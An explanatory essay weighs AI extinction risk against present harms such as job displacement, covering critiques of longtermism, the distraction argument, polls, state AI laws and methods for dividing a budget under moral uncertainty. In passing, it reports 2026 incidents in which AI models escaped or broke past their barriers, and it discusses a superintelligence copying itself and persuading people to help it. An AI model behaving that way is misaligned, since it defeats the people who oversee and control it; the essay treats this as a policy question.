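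They still take existential risk seriously and say people need to compare and rank large risks. Their argument is best read as a claim about duty. It gives governments a reason to treat displaced workers fairly even if capability risks are far worse, but it doesn't show that both problems deserve equal budgets. It also doesn't give the people left behind less reason to fear a catastrophe, since they would die in it too.

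### Where the ideas come from

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a more hostile explanation of why so many people in technology care about the distant future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to enhance human abilities). Gebru and Torres say that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps AI companies avoid accountability. They would rather researchers built systems for well-defined tasks, because those systems can be tested for safety.

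An idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to link smoking with lung cancer, and they were right. An ugly history is a good reason to check an idea again, particularly its assumptions about whose lives are worth living, but we still have to judge the idea on the evidence. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, also questions whether a single label for seven different movements is informative.

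An earlier dispute shows why a critic's motives are a poor guide to whether the criticism is right. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that the first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk. Avital Balwit objected in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Torres had left out the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. Torres noted in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit worked at the institute Bostrom ran. The disclosure was fair, but readers could check the quotation themselves regardless of who employed her.

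The fear of powerful machines is also older than these movements. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world. The mathematician Alan Turing warned in 1951 that we should expect machines to "take control". Hinton and many of the researchers who signed the Statement on AI Risk came to the subject through their own work on AI. Surveys also find concern among the public.

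### Who gets to decide

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2021) argues that effective altruism steers money towards projects whose results donors can measure and away from changing the institutions that cause suffering. A charity can count the bednets it hands out, for example, but it can't measure how much it contributed to a successful labour movement. By the time Crary (2023) published *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, groups linked to effective altruism were directing more than $400 million a year.

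A defender can answer that the aim of doing the most good is compatible with political change. Many proposals for AI safety are political, such as treaties, public regulators and limits on the most advanced systems. Crary's objection therefore applies less to AI safety than to bednets. But a few rich donors can still decide which research gets done, and the people who live with the results can't vote those donors out.

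Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, make a similar complaint. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they call research on global catastrophes vital but doubt that its current methods are adequate, and they warn of the dangers of exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe. In a later version, they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach defines existential risk by the loss of enormous future value, and most people don't share the values behind that definition. Bostrom, for instance, classifies permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. That would include a future in which humanity lived contentedly for a million years but never developed much more advanced technology, although many people would be glad of such a future.

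This is a strong objection to letting a small group decide which futures count as failures. But it barely weakens the case for preventing human extinction, which people with very different values want to avoid.

Longtermists reply that democracy excludes people too, because future people have no vote and present voters can ignore them. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says that we can't give future people real political power but can act as their trustees. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. But someone has to appoint the trustees and be able to dismiss them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law its elected assembly passed. This arrangement is more democratic than leaving the job to a foundation. Such a commissioner could speak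 for future people on both extinction and the climate.

How people define "safety" also affects who has a say in AI priorities. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that technical research alone can't make advanced AI safe. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in such research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called for a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. For example, even if engineers make a hospital's AI follow instructions perfectly, patients still need to know who gives the instructions and how to challenge them.

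Some people worry that a wider definition of AI safety would confuse very different problems. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, said in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that preventing extinction is obviously different from making image generators show a more diverse range of people. He is right, but calling both problems AI safety doesn't require giving them equal priority. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. Extinction would then keep whatever priority could be justified, and nobody could dismiss a displaced translator's complaint merely because it wasn't about safety.

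## Whether the two concerns compete for attention, money and law

A government can owe help to a translator displaced by AI and also owe everyone protection from catastrophe. Many critics accept this in principle but think that in practice talk of extinction pushes the translator's problem off the agenda. There is now some evidence on whether it does.

### The distraction argument

Critics have mostly made this argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it in two premises and a conclusion:

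1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, helps AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

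Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. AI executives are prominent in the debate, as tobacco and energy executives were in debates about their own industries, but tobacco and energy companies usually played down their risks. There is also little sign that AI companies want the public to dwell on future dangers. Whistleblowers have accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

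Swoboda and colleagues doubt the second premise because the total amount of attention isn't always fixed. Suppose a legislature passes ten AI laws a year, eight of them on matters such as jobs and privacy. If alarm about extinction raises the total to 15, of which six concern catastrophe, the other matters get nine laws instead of eight, even though their share falls from 80% to 60%. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady as extinction became a popular topic, and that AI ethics organisations were still getting funding. This is weak evidence, because interest in AI in general was growing that year, and searches about AI ethics might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

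Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers can check the reasoning, but the political evidence is a handful of examples, and a critic might have chosen others, such as the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which put existential risk first. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems.

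### What alarming headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on ordinary readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments involved 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Each headline came with a short opening text. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between the groups.

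Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
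| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so a few results were bound to look statistically significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the two figures for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm remained significant.

If the headlines distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only one fell, by 0.42 points in the May experiment, and that fall narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted *P* of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). The June experiment had more participants and found no fall. Its result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

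However, a rating scale doesn't force anyone to choose. A senator can rate both problems ten out of ten and still have time for only one hearing, and a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. Reading five headlines is also very different from being exposed to years of news and lobbying. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes makes a more cautious claim than the paper's title does, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* recommends assuming that distraction claims are generally false. The experiment can't support so broad a rule, because it tested readers rather than lawmakers or grantmakers.

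### Public opinion after the warnings of 2026

The events of 2026 provide a rough test outside the laboratory. Between spring and autumn, Americans heard about the companies' escaped models and Coxon's resignation. If fear of extinction crowds out other worries, those worries should have faded.

The two concerns don't seem to have competed for public attention. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). At the end of September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) put the figure at 53%, a difference within the margin of error, although 73% were now at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reported that in October about eight in ten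 Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the year, according to *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026).

People often hold several of these worries at once. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about its other effects. This does not show how worried people would have been about jobs if nobody had mentioned extinction.

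When the two concerns compete for the public's attention, extinction tends to get less of it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 65% see a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 62% see a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without it, but only 33% see a high risk of extinction. When voters have to choose which worries them more, they lean towards economic disruption over loss of control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, say that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs or mental health.

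The polls count against the idea that extinction has captured the public's attention. They measure what people worry about, which is a poor guide to how large each risk is.

### Whether work on present harms would be enough

Some critics think extinction needs little separate attention, because dealing with today's problems would also prevent it. Swoboda and colleagues examine two arguments of this kind.

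According to the *argument from human frailty*, AI could destroy humanity only with the help of human failings, such as recklessness, greed or lack of foresight. On this view, people already have good reasons to correct these failings, so they need not spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that someone may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter. A manager who is tempted to skip safety tests before a release, for example, needs to know which test could reveal a disaster. If defenders stretched "frailty" to cover every possible mistake, nobody could use the argument to decide what to fix.

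The *checkpoints argument* holds that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI system. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay, point out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories were all automated, and people could intervene at each stage on the way there. (One of the four is a vice president at Google, so the sceptics have interests to declare too.)

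Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail. A superintelligent system could break into computers without permission, copy itself elsewhere, and persuade people to help it. The best time to stop is before anyone builds one, but people may not recognise that moment, and no laboratory joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. The break-ins of 2026 partly support each side, because the models got past their barriers but the companies then paused some of their tests.

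Richards and colleagues also argue that because human attention is finite, prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". But work on known harms uses up attention too, so the asymmetry holds only if that work also addresses the risk of extinction. Some of it does. Keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons protects people from today's flawed systems and from more capable ones later. Other work does not, such as checking hiring software for racial bias, which protects job applicants but won't stop a terrorist from making a pathogen.

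### Following the money

The two concerns do compete for the money of a donor deciding where the next dollar will do the most good. But both budgets are tiny beside what companies spend on building AI. 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on society. Birnbaum reported in March 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and their planned spending has since risen to about $725 billion.

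That is roughly $2 billion a day, so the four companies spend $50 million in 36 minutes and $200 million in under two and a half hours. The figures come from different years, and some of the infrastructure will be used for other purposes, but even a fiftyfold error would leave a large gap. Moving every safety researcher's budget to displaced workers, or the reverse, would hardly change that gap.

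Investors put this money into data centres because they expect a profit, and most of it would never have gone to either cause. So the conflict with the companies is more about rules than money. Protecting workers, towns or humanity as a whole may require rules that raise AI companies' costs or slow them down, and some in the industry spend heavily to prevent such rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the two largest networks of AI super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries. That is about as much as the world spent on AI safety in 2020. Campaigners for stricter rules also have wealthy donors.

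Translators displaced by AI and researchers who worry about human extinction therefore have more to fear from the pressure to build AI quickly and with few rules than from each other.

### Which concern recent laws serve

When Governor Newsom of California vetoed a bill on each of the two concerns, the main competing interest both times was business rather than the other concern. In 2024 he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, but vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of automated decisions. In 2026 he signed a narrower version of the employment bill. He gave similar reasons for both vetoes. He worried that the 2024 bill would burden AI companies and hold back innovation, and he objected that the 2025 bill would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

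The new employment law, which takes effect in July 2027, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone (National Law Review, *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must check the decision against other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file, and the employer must tell the worker. Another law covers mass layoffs caused by automation. From January 2027, the notices employers already have to give must list the jobs affected and the functions machines are taking over (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). That should also help economists, who have struggled to separate AI's effect on employment from other causes.

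In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois is the third state with such a law, after California and New York, but the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

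The law also stops local governments in Illinois from regulating AI themselves, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A city that wanted its own rules for hiring software, for example, might now be unable to make them. A law about catastrophic risks may therefore have made it harder to address AI's other effects. But the audits would work just as well without that clause, so the legislature didn't have to choose between the two concerns.

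The European Union's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, serves neither concern. The delay, until December 2027 at the earliest, gives companies more time to comply, but it leaves applicants without the new protection and does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The table sorts these measures and some hypothetical ones by their likely effects.

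| Measure | Effect on capability risks | Effect on people's work and surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of large data centres, with their chips, power and water use | Shows regulators where someone could train a dangerous model | Helps towns and utilities plan |
| Yearly audits of advanced developers (Illinois) | Could catch dangerous practices | Little |
| Human check before an automated firing (California) | Little | Protects workers from errors |
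| Ban on releasing the most powerful models for anyone to download | Makes misuse harder | May strengthen monopolies |
| Ban on local AI rules (Illinois) | Little | May leave residents less protected |
| Subsidies for faster AI development | Leave less time for safety research | May raise incomes, but displace workers sooner |
| Delay to high-risk rules (EU) | Little | Leaves people unprotected for longer |

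Richards and colleagues give the ban on open release as an example of a real conflict, because it could make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market. Most of the other measures affect mainly one concern, so a legislature with enough time could pass the useful measures for both concerns.

### Slowing AI development

Slowing AI down looks like the ideal policy for both concerns. It would give safety researchers more time and spread job losses over more years, which matters because workers lose about twice as much when they are laid off in a slump. It is also popular. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

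But "slowing AI" can mean several policies, and they help different people. A limit on training more capable models would address the fear of losing control. It might do little for the translator, because the models that threaten her job already exist and her clients could keep adopting them. Data centres might not use less electricity either, since companies could use the chips freed from training to run existing models. A limit on replacing workers with AI would help the translator, but a laboratory could still build a dangerous system and use it only internally.

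In November 2026, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including an outright ban in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). A local ban spares a town the data centre's noise and water use, but the company may build in another state or country, and then neither the world's emissions nor the capability risk falls. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and development would slow everywhere.

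A slowdown also has drawbacks for both concerns. If only the most careful companies slow down, the less careful ones may take the lead. If companies keep buying chips during a pause in training, AI could improve suddenly when the pause ends, and many workers could lose their jobs at once.

Delay would postpone AI's benefits as well. Suppose a two-year pause lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, but also delays medical advances that would have cut the yearly death rate by 0.1 percentage points. The pause would then lead to as many deaths as it prevents (2 × 0.1 = 0.2). It might still be worthwhile, because the people who die of disease are mostly old and lose fewer years of life than the average victim of a catastrophe. But if the pause reduced the risk by much less, or the delayed medicine were much better, it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows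 the real figures. So although both groups of worried people like the idea of a slowdown, the case for it depends on how much it would reduce the risk.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can support the same policy without agreeing on which concern matters more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorised agreement*. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommend such agreements for AI. They think researchers with near-term and long-term concerns can work together on selected policies for different reasons. Richards and colleagues don't think extinction by AI should be a global priority, but they also regret that the two groups have drifted apart.

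Votes against data centres are a rough example of how the two concerns can lead to the same vote, since someone who fears superintelligence could side with people who object for other reasons. In a survey reported in Talking Points Memo, which asked Americans to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers.

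Such an alliance may not last. If a company recycled its water, quietened its fans and paid for its own clean power, most of the neighbours might drop their objections, leaving the person who feared superintelligence to object alone. The allies could guard against this by asking for separate conditions from the start. A building permit might cap the centre's water use and also require an independent safety audit of any advanced model trained there, so that meeting one condition wouldn't excuse the company from the other.

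## Dividing effort under moral uncertainty

The moral disagreements that divide campaigners on AI can also exist within one person. A foundation's director may know all the evidence about AI and still be unsure whether it is a loss if future generations never exist, or whether one worker's strong claim to assistance outweighs many people's weaker claims. This is *moral uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which moral theory is right.

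She still has to decide how to spend the foundation's money before philosophers agree, because it helps nobody until it is spent. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) opens with a similar case, in which someone is torn between a theory on which she should rectify injustices in her community and one on which she should reduce existential risks.

### One budget and three theories

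Suppose the director has $100 million to divide between *capability work*, which reduces capability risks, and *structural work*, which helps people harmed by AI's structural effects. She takes three theories seriously. The longtermist theory counts every future generation. The present-welfare theory adds up the wellbeing of people alive today. The justice theory puts the strongest individual claims first.

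The table shows her *credence* in each theory (how likely she thinks it is to be right) and how much good the whole budget would do according to that theory. All the numbers are invented.

| Theory | Credence | Score for capability work | Score for structural work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 20% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Present-welfare | 50% | 4 | 6 |
| Justice | 30% | 2 | 8 |

So she thinks structural work is 80% likely to be the better choice, but if capability work is better, it may be better by an enormous margin.

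### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest method, which philosophers call *My Favourite Theory*, is to follow the moral theory a person thinks is most likely to be true. An option is appropriate if and only if that theory permits it. The director thinks the present-welfare theory is the most likely, and on that theory structural work scores 6 and capability work scores 4, so structural work gets the whole $100 million.

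The result depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she realises that the present-welfare theory is really three theories with different accounts of wellbeing, and that the justice theory is really two. If she splits each theory's credence equally among its versions, each version of the present-welfare theory gets about 17% and each version of the justice theory gets 15%. The longtermist theory is now her favourite at 20%, so the whole budget goes to capability work, even though she still thinks structural work is 80% likely to be better.

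Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as versions of the same one only if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that this divides theories so finely that nobody has more than a tiny credence in any of them. They imagine a woman who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and is 98% sure that benefits to the worse-off deserve extra weight, but is unsure how much. The rule splits that 98% into 98 theories at 1% each, so utilitarianism becomes her favourite theory and she has to follow it, even though she is 98% sure it is false.

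The director could instead choose the option most likely to be right. That is structural work, which has an 80% chance of being right however she counts the theories. But this ignores how serious her mistake would be if she were wrong. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who has one dose of a drug and two patients, a sick human and a sick chimpanzee. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Giving the whole dose to either patient might be gravely wrong. Dividing it would be slightly wrong on both theories, but it still seems sensible.

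### Weighing how much is at stake

MacAskill and colleagues think people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat uncertainty about facts. An option's *choiceworthiness* on a theory is the strength of the moral reasons that the theory gives for choosing it. Their rule is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, by multiplying an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adding the results:

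- capability work scores 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 202.6;
- structural work scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.4.

The whole budget now goes to capability work, and it would still do so if the director's credence in the longtermist theory fell to 1%. Structural work would get the budget instead only if that credence were below about 0.35%, with the remaining credence divided between the other theories in the same proportions as before.

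This calculation assumes that all the scores are in the same unit. Suppose she divides both longtermist scores by 1,000, to get 1 and 0.01. Capability work still scores 100 times as high as structural work on that theory, but the expected scores are now 2.8 for capability work and 5.4 for structural work. So the answer depends on whether it makes sense to say that more is at stake on one moral theory than on another.

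Comparing the longtermist and present-welfare theories seems reasonable. Both could put the same value on a good year of life for someone alive today, and the longtermist theory would simply count more people. Comparing either with the justice theory is harder, because that theory ranks people's claims by strength and may not add anything up.

Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. Total utilitarians care about the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarians care about the average. Suppose the two theories agree on how much is at stake in a world with one person. In a world of eight billion, giving one person an extra point of wellbeing raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth, so total utilitarianism outweighs average utilitarianism in almost every decision. If we assume instead that they agree in a world of 10^100 people, average utilitarianism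 outweighs total utilitarianism in almost every decision in the world of eight billion. Baker says that MacAskill and colleagues think many theories share a scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of them all. Other philosophers doubt that such a scale exists.

If the director thinks the stakes can't be compared across theories, she can rescale each theory so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Capability work is best only on the longtermist theory, so its expected score is 0.2, while structural work's is 0.8. This reverses the verdict because rescaling keeps each theory's ranking but discards the size of the gap between options. A lead of 990 points on the longtermist theory and a lead of 2 points on the present-welfare theory both become 1.

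Rescaling from 0 to 1 is meant to give theories equal influence, but it can favour theories that sort every act into two categories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has a 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. On the utilitarian theory, the worst act is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. After rescaling, a lie counts as equally bad, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to rescale theories by their variance, or how widely each theory's scores are spread over all the options. With only two options, the director's verdict stays the same.

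Any such rescaling gives equally credible views equal weight, even when much more seems to be at stake on one of them. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's view that we must give up a great deal to help people in need and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, she should spend far more on helping others than on bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, also finds that both My Favourite Theory and rescaling by variance can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all plausible.

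### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) sketched a different approach, which he called a kind of metaphor. A person imagines that delegates for each moral theory meet in a parliament and decide what she should do. Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out the rules in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, so the director's parliament has 20 longtermists, 50 defenders of present welfare and 30 defenders of justice.

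The delegates negotiate and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. But they believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This false belief gives the majority a reason to bargain, since without it the other 80 delegates could ignore the 20 longtermists.

If they reach no deal, structural work wins by 80 votes to 20. But suppose they could also fund independent audits that check AI systems for both dangerous abilities and effects on workers. The table compares the delegates' expected scores from the lottery with their scores from the audits (again, the scores are invented).

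| Delegates | Expected score from the lottery | Score for the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 208 | 300 |
| Present-welfare | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Justice | 6.8 | 7 |

All the delegates prefer the audits to the lottery, so they could agree to vote for the audits. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would not select the audits. Without rescaling, they score 65, far below capability work's 202.6. With each theory rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they score 0.76, just below structural work's 0.8. Newberry and Ord think finding such compromises is one of the parliament's strengths.

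Majority votes can also produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose a third of the delegates rank jobs first, climate second and AI safety third. Another third rank climate first, then safety, then jobs, and the rest rank safety first, then jobs, then climate. Two thirds then prefer jobs to climate, two thirds prefer climate to safety, and two thirds prefer safety to jobs. If the director put these choices to her parliament one at a time, its advice would be inconsistent.

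### Bargaining with a formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula that economists use for negotiations. It selects the option with the largest product of

(score − score without a deal)^credence

where the product has one such factor for each theory. The score without a deal is the *disagreement point*.

Suppose a fraction *x* of the director's budget goes to capability work, and every dollar does as much good as the last. If failing to agree would bring the worst result on each theory, the formula maximises

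(990*x*)^0.2 × [2(1 − *x*)]^0.5 × [6(1 − *x*)]^0.3

The product is largest at *x* = 0.2, so capability work gets $20 million and structural work gets $80 million. The numbers 990, 2 and 6 only multiply the product by a constant, so they don't affect the split, and the longtermist theory would get the same share even if its lead were a million points.

However, the split depends heavily on the disagreement point. If structural work got all the money in the absence of a deal, any other split would be worse on the present-welfare and justice theories, so no deal would be possible and structural work would keep everything. In a real negotiation, something definite happens if the talks fail, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for one person's uncertainty.

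The size of the stakes can matter when the bargain covers several decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, under which the decision about the money matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the decision about killing does. If she settles the two questions separately, the formula prescribes a coin toss for each, and her expected score in the example is 0 on both theories. If she settles them together, she can refuse to kill and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories, where the best possible score is 10.

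This helps trades, but it makes the formula's recommendation depend on how many decisions a person considers at once, and nobody can consider all the decisions of a lifetime together. The formula also ranks a certain $20 million for capability work equally with a 20% chance of the whole $100 million. Most people who want to split a budget would not be equally happy to gamble it. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but in the published paper they call the comparison an open question.

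### Splitting the money between worldviews

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defends putting substantial resources behind each worldview that a foundation finds highly plausible. This method doesn't require the foundation to imagine a negotiation. A worldview can combine moral and factual beliefs, such as a view about how much chickens matter compared with people. The simplest rule is to match each worldview's share to the foundation's credence in it, though the method doesn't require this. That rule would give capability work $20 million and structural work $80 million.

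Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky then led, gave several reasons for this approach. If returns diminish, splitting the money can do the most good in expectation. A foundation with staff in several fields can also change course more easily when its views change.

Another reason to divide resources is that people with different values might agree to share a fortune before knowing which of them would control it. Suppose three donors with different worldviews each have an equal chance of controlling the money. If a third of it does more than a third as much good as all of it, each donor does more good on average with a guaranteed third. If every dollar does the same amount of good, they gain nothing from the agreement unless they dislike risk.

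In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each bucket would depend on credence in the worldview, how much value is at stake under it, and fairness agreements between worldviews. Counting the value at stake requires comparing value across worldviews, a problem that splitting by credence alone avoids.

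Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor who is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours the distant future. One proposal is that she give 60% of her donations to global health. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, also starts by dividing resources according to credence, but then lets imagined representatives of the theories bargain. For example, if AI safety projects needed skilled people more than money, the longtermist representative could trade some of her share of a foundation's money for more of its staff time.

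Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets people try such allocations. Users choose which worldviews have delegates in the parliament, and the tool models how those delegates would divide money among charitable projects. The worldviews include attitudes to risk as well as moral theories, so two people who agree about whose welfare matters can still get different results. The tool can show users how much the result depends on their assumptions, but they still have to decide which assumptions to believe.

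### How diminishing returns change the answer

The examples with the director's budget have assumed that the last dollar does as much good as the first. Suppose instead that four times as much money does only twice as much good. If a fraction *x* goes to capability work, the split's score on each theory is then

capability score × √*x* + structural score × √(1 − *x*)

The best budget is now a mixture under each theory, with capability work receiving 99.99% under the longtermist theory, 31% under the present-welfare theory and 6% under the justice theory. The table shows capability work's share under each method.

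| Method | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest theory | 0% | 31% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, unadjusted | 100% | 99.9% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, each theory rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0% | 33% |
| Bargaining formula | 20% | 37% |
| Split by credence | 20% | 37% |

The bargaining formula again uses the worst result under each theory as the disagreement point. The split by credence divides each worldview's share of the money in the same proportions that the worldview recommends for the whole budget.

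With diminishing returns, every method except unadjusted expected choiceworthiness gives capability work about a third of the money. The shares are this similar partly because of the invented scores, but the reason for funding both kinds of work applies more generally. The first few million dollars can pay for the best projects of either kind, so even someone certain of the present-welfare theory would fund some capability work. Unadjusted expected choiceworthiness gives structural work only about $133,000 because the longtermist scores are much larger than the others.

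Returns may hardly diminish for a small donor. If she has $1,000 and others already spend millions on both kinds of work, her last dollar does about as much good as her first. Diminishing returns then give her little reason to split the money, though she might still split it as a compromise between moral theories.

### What happens if the risk doubles

The scores also depend on facts. Suppose the director's scores for capability work assume a 1% risk of catastrophe, and she raises her estimate to 2% after seeing new evidence. If the work removes the same fraction of the larger risk, it does twice as much good on every theory. Its scores rise to 2,000 on the longtermist theory, 8 on the present-welfare theory and 4 on the justice theory, while the scores for structural work stay the same.

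The present-welfare theory now favours capability work by 8 to 6. With constant returns, the methods respond as follows:

- following the likeliest theory moves the whole budget from structural to capability work;
- with each theory rescaled from 0 to 1, capability work leads by 0.7 to 0.3;
- the bargaining formula and the split by credence raise capability work's share from 20% to 70%;
- unadjusted expected choiceworthiness still gives everything to capability work.

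The director's moral views have not changed. Published estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of two, so better evidence about the risk could matter more than further moral argument for someone with her credences.

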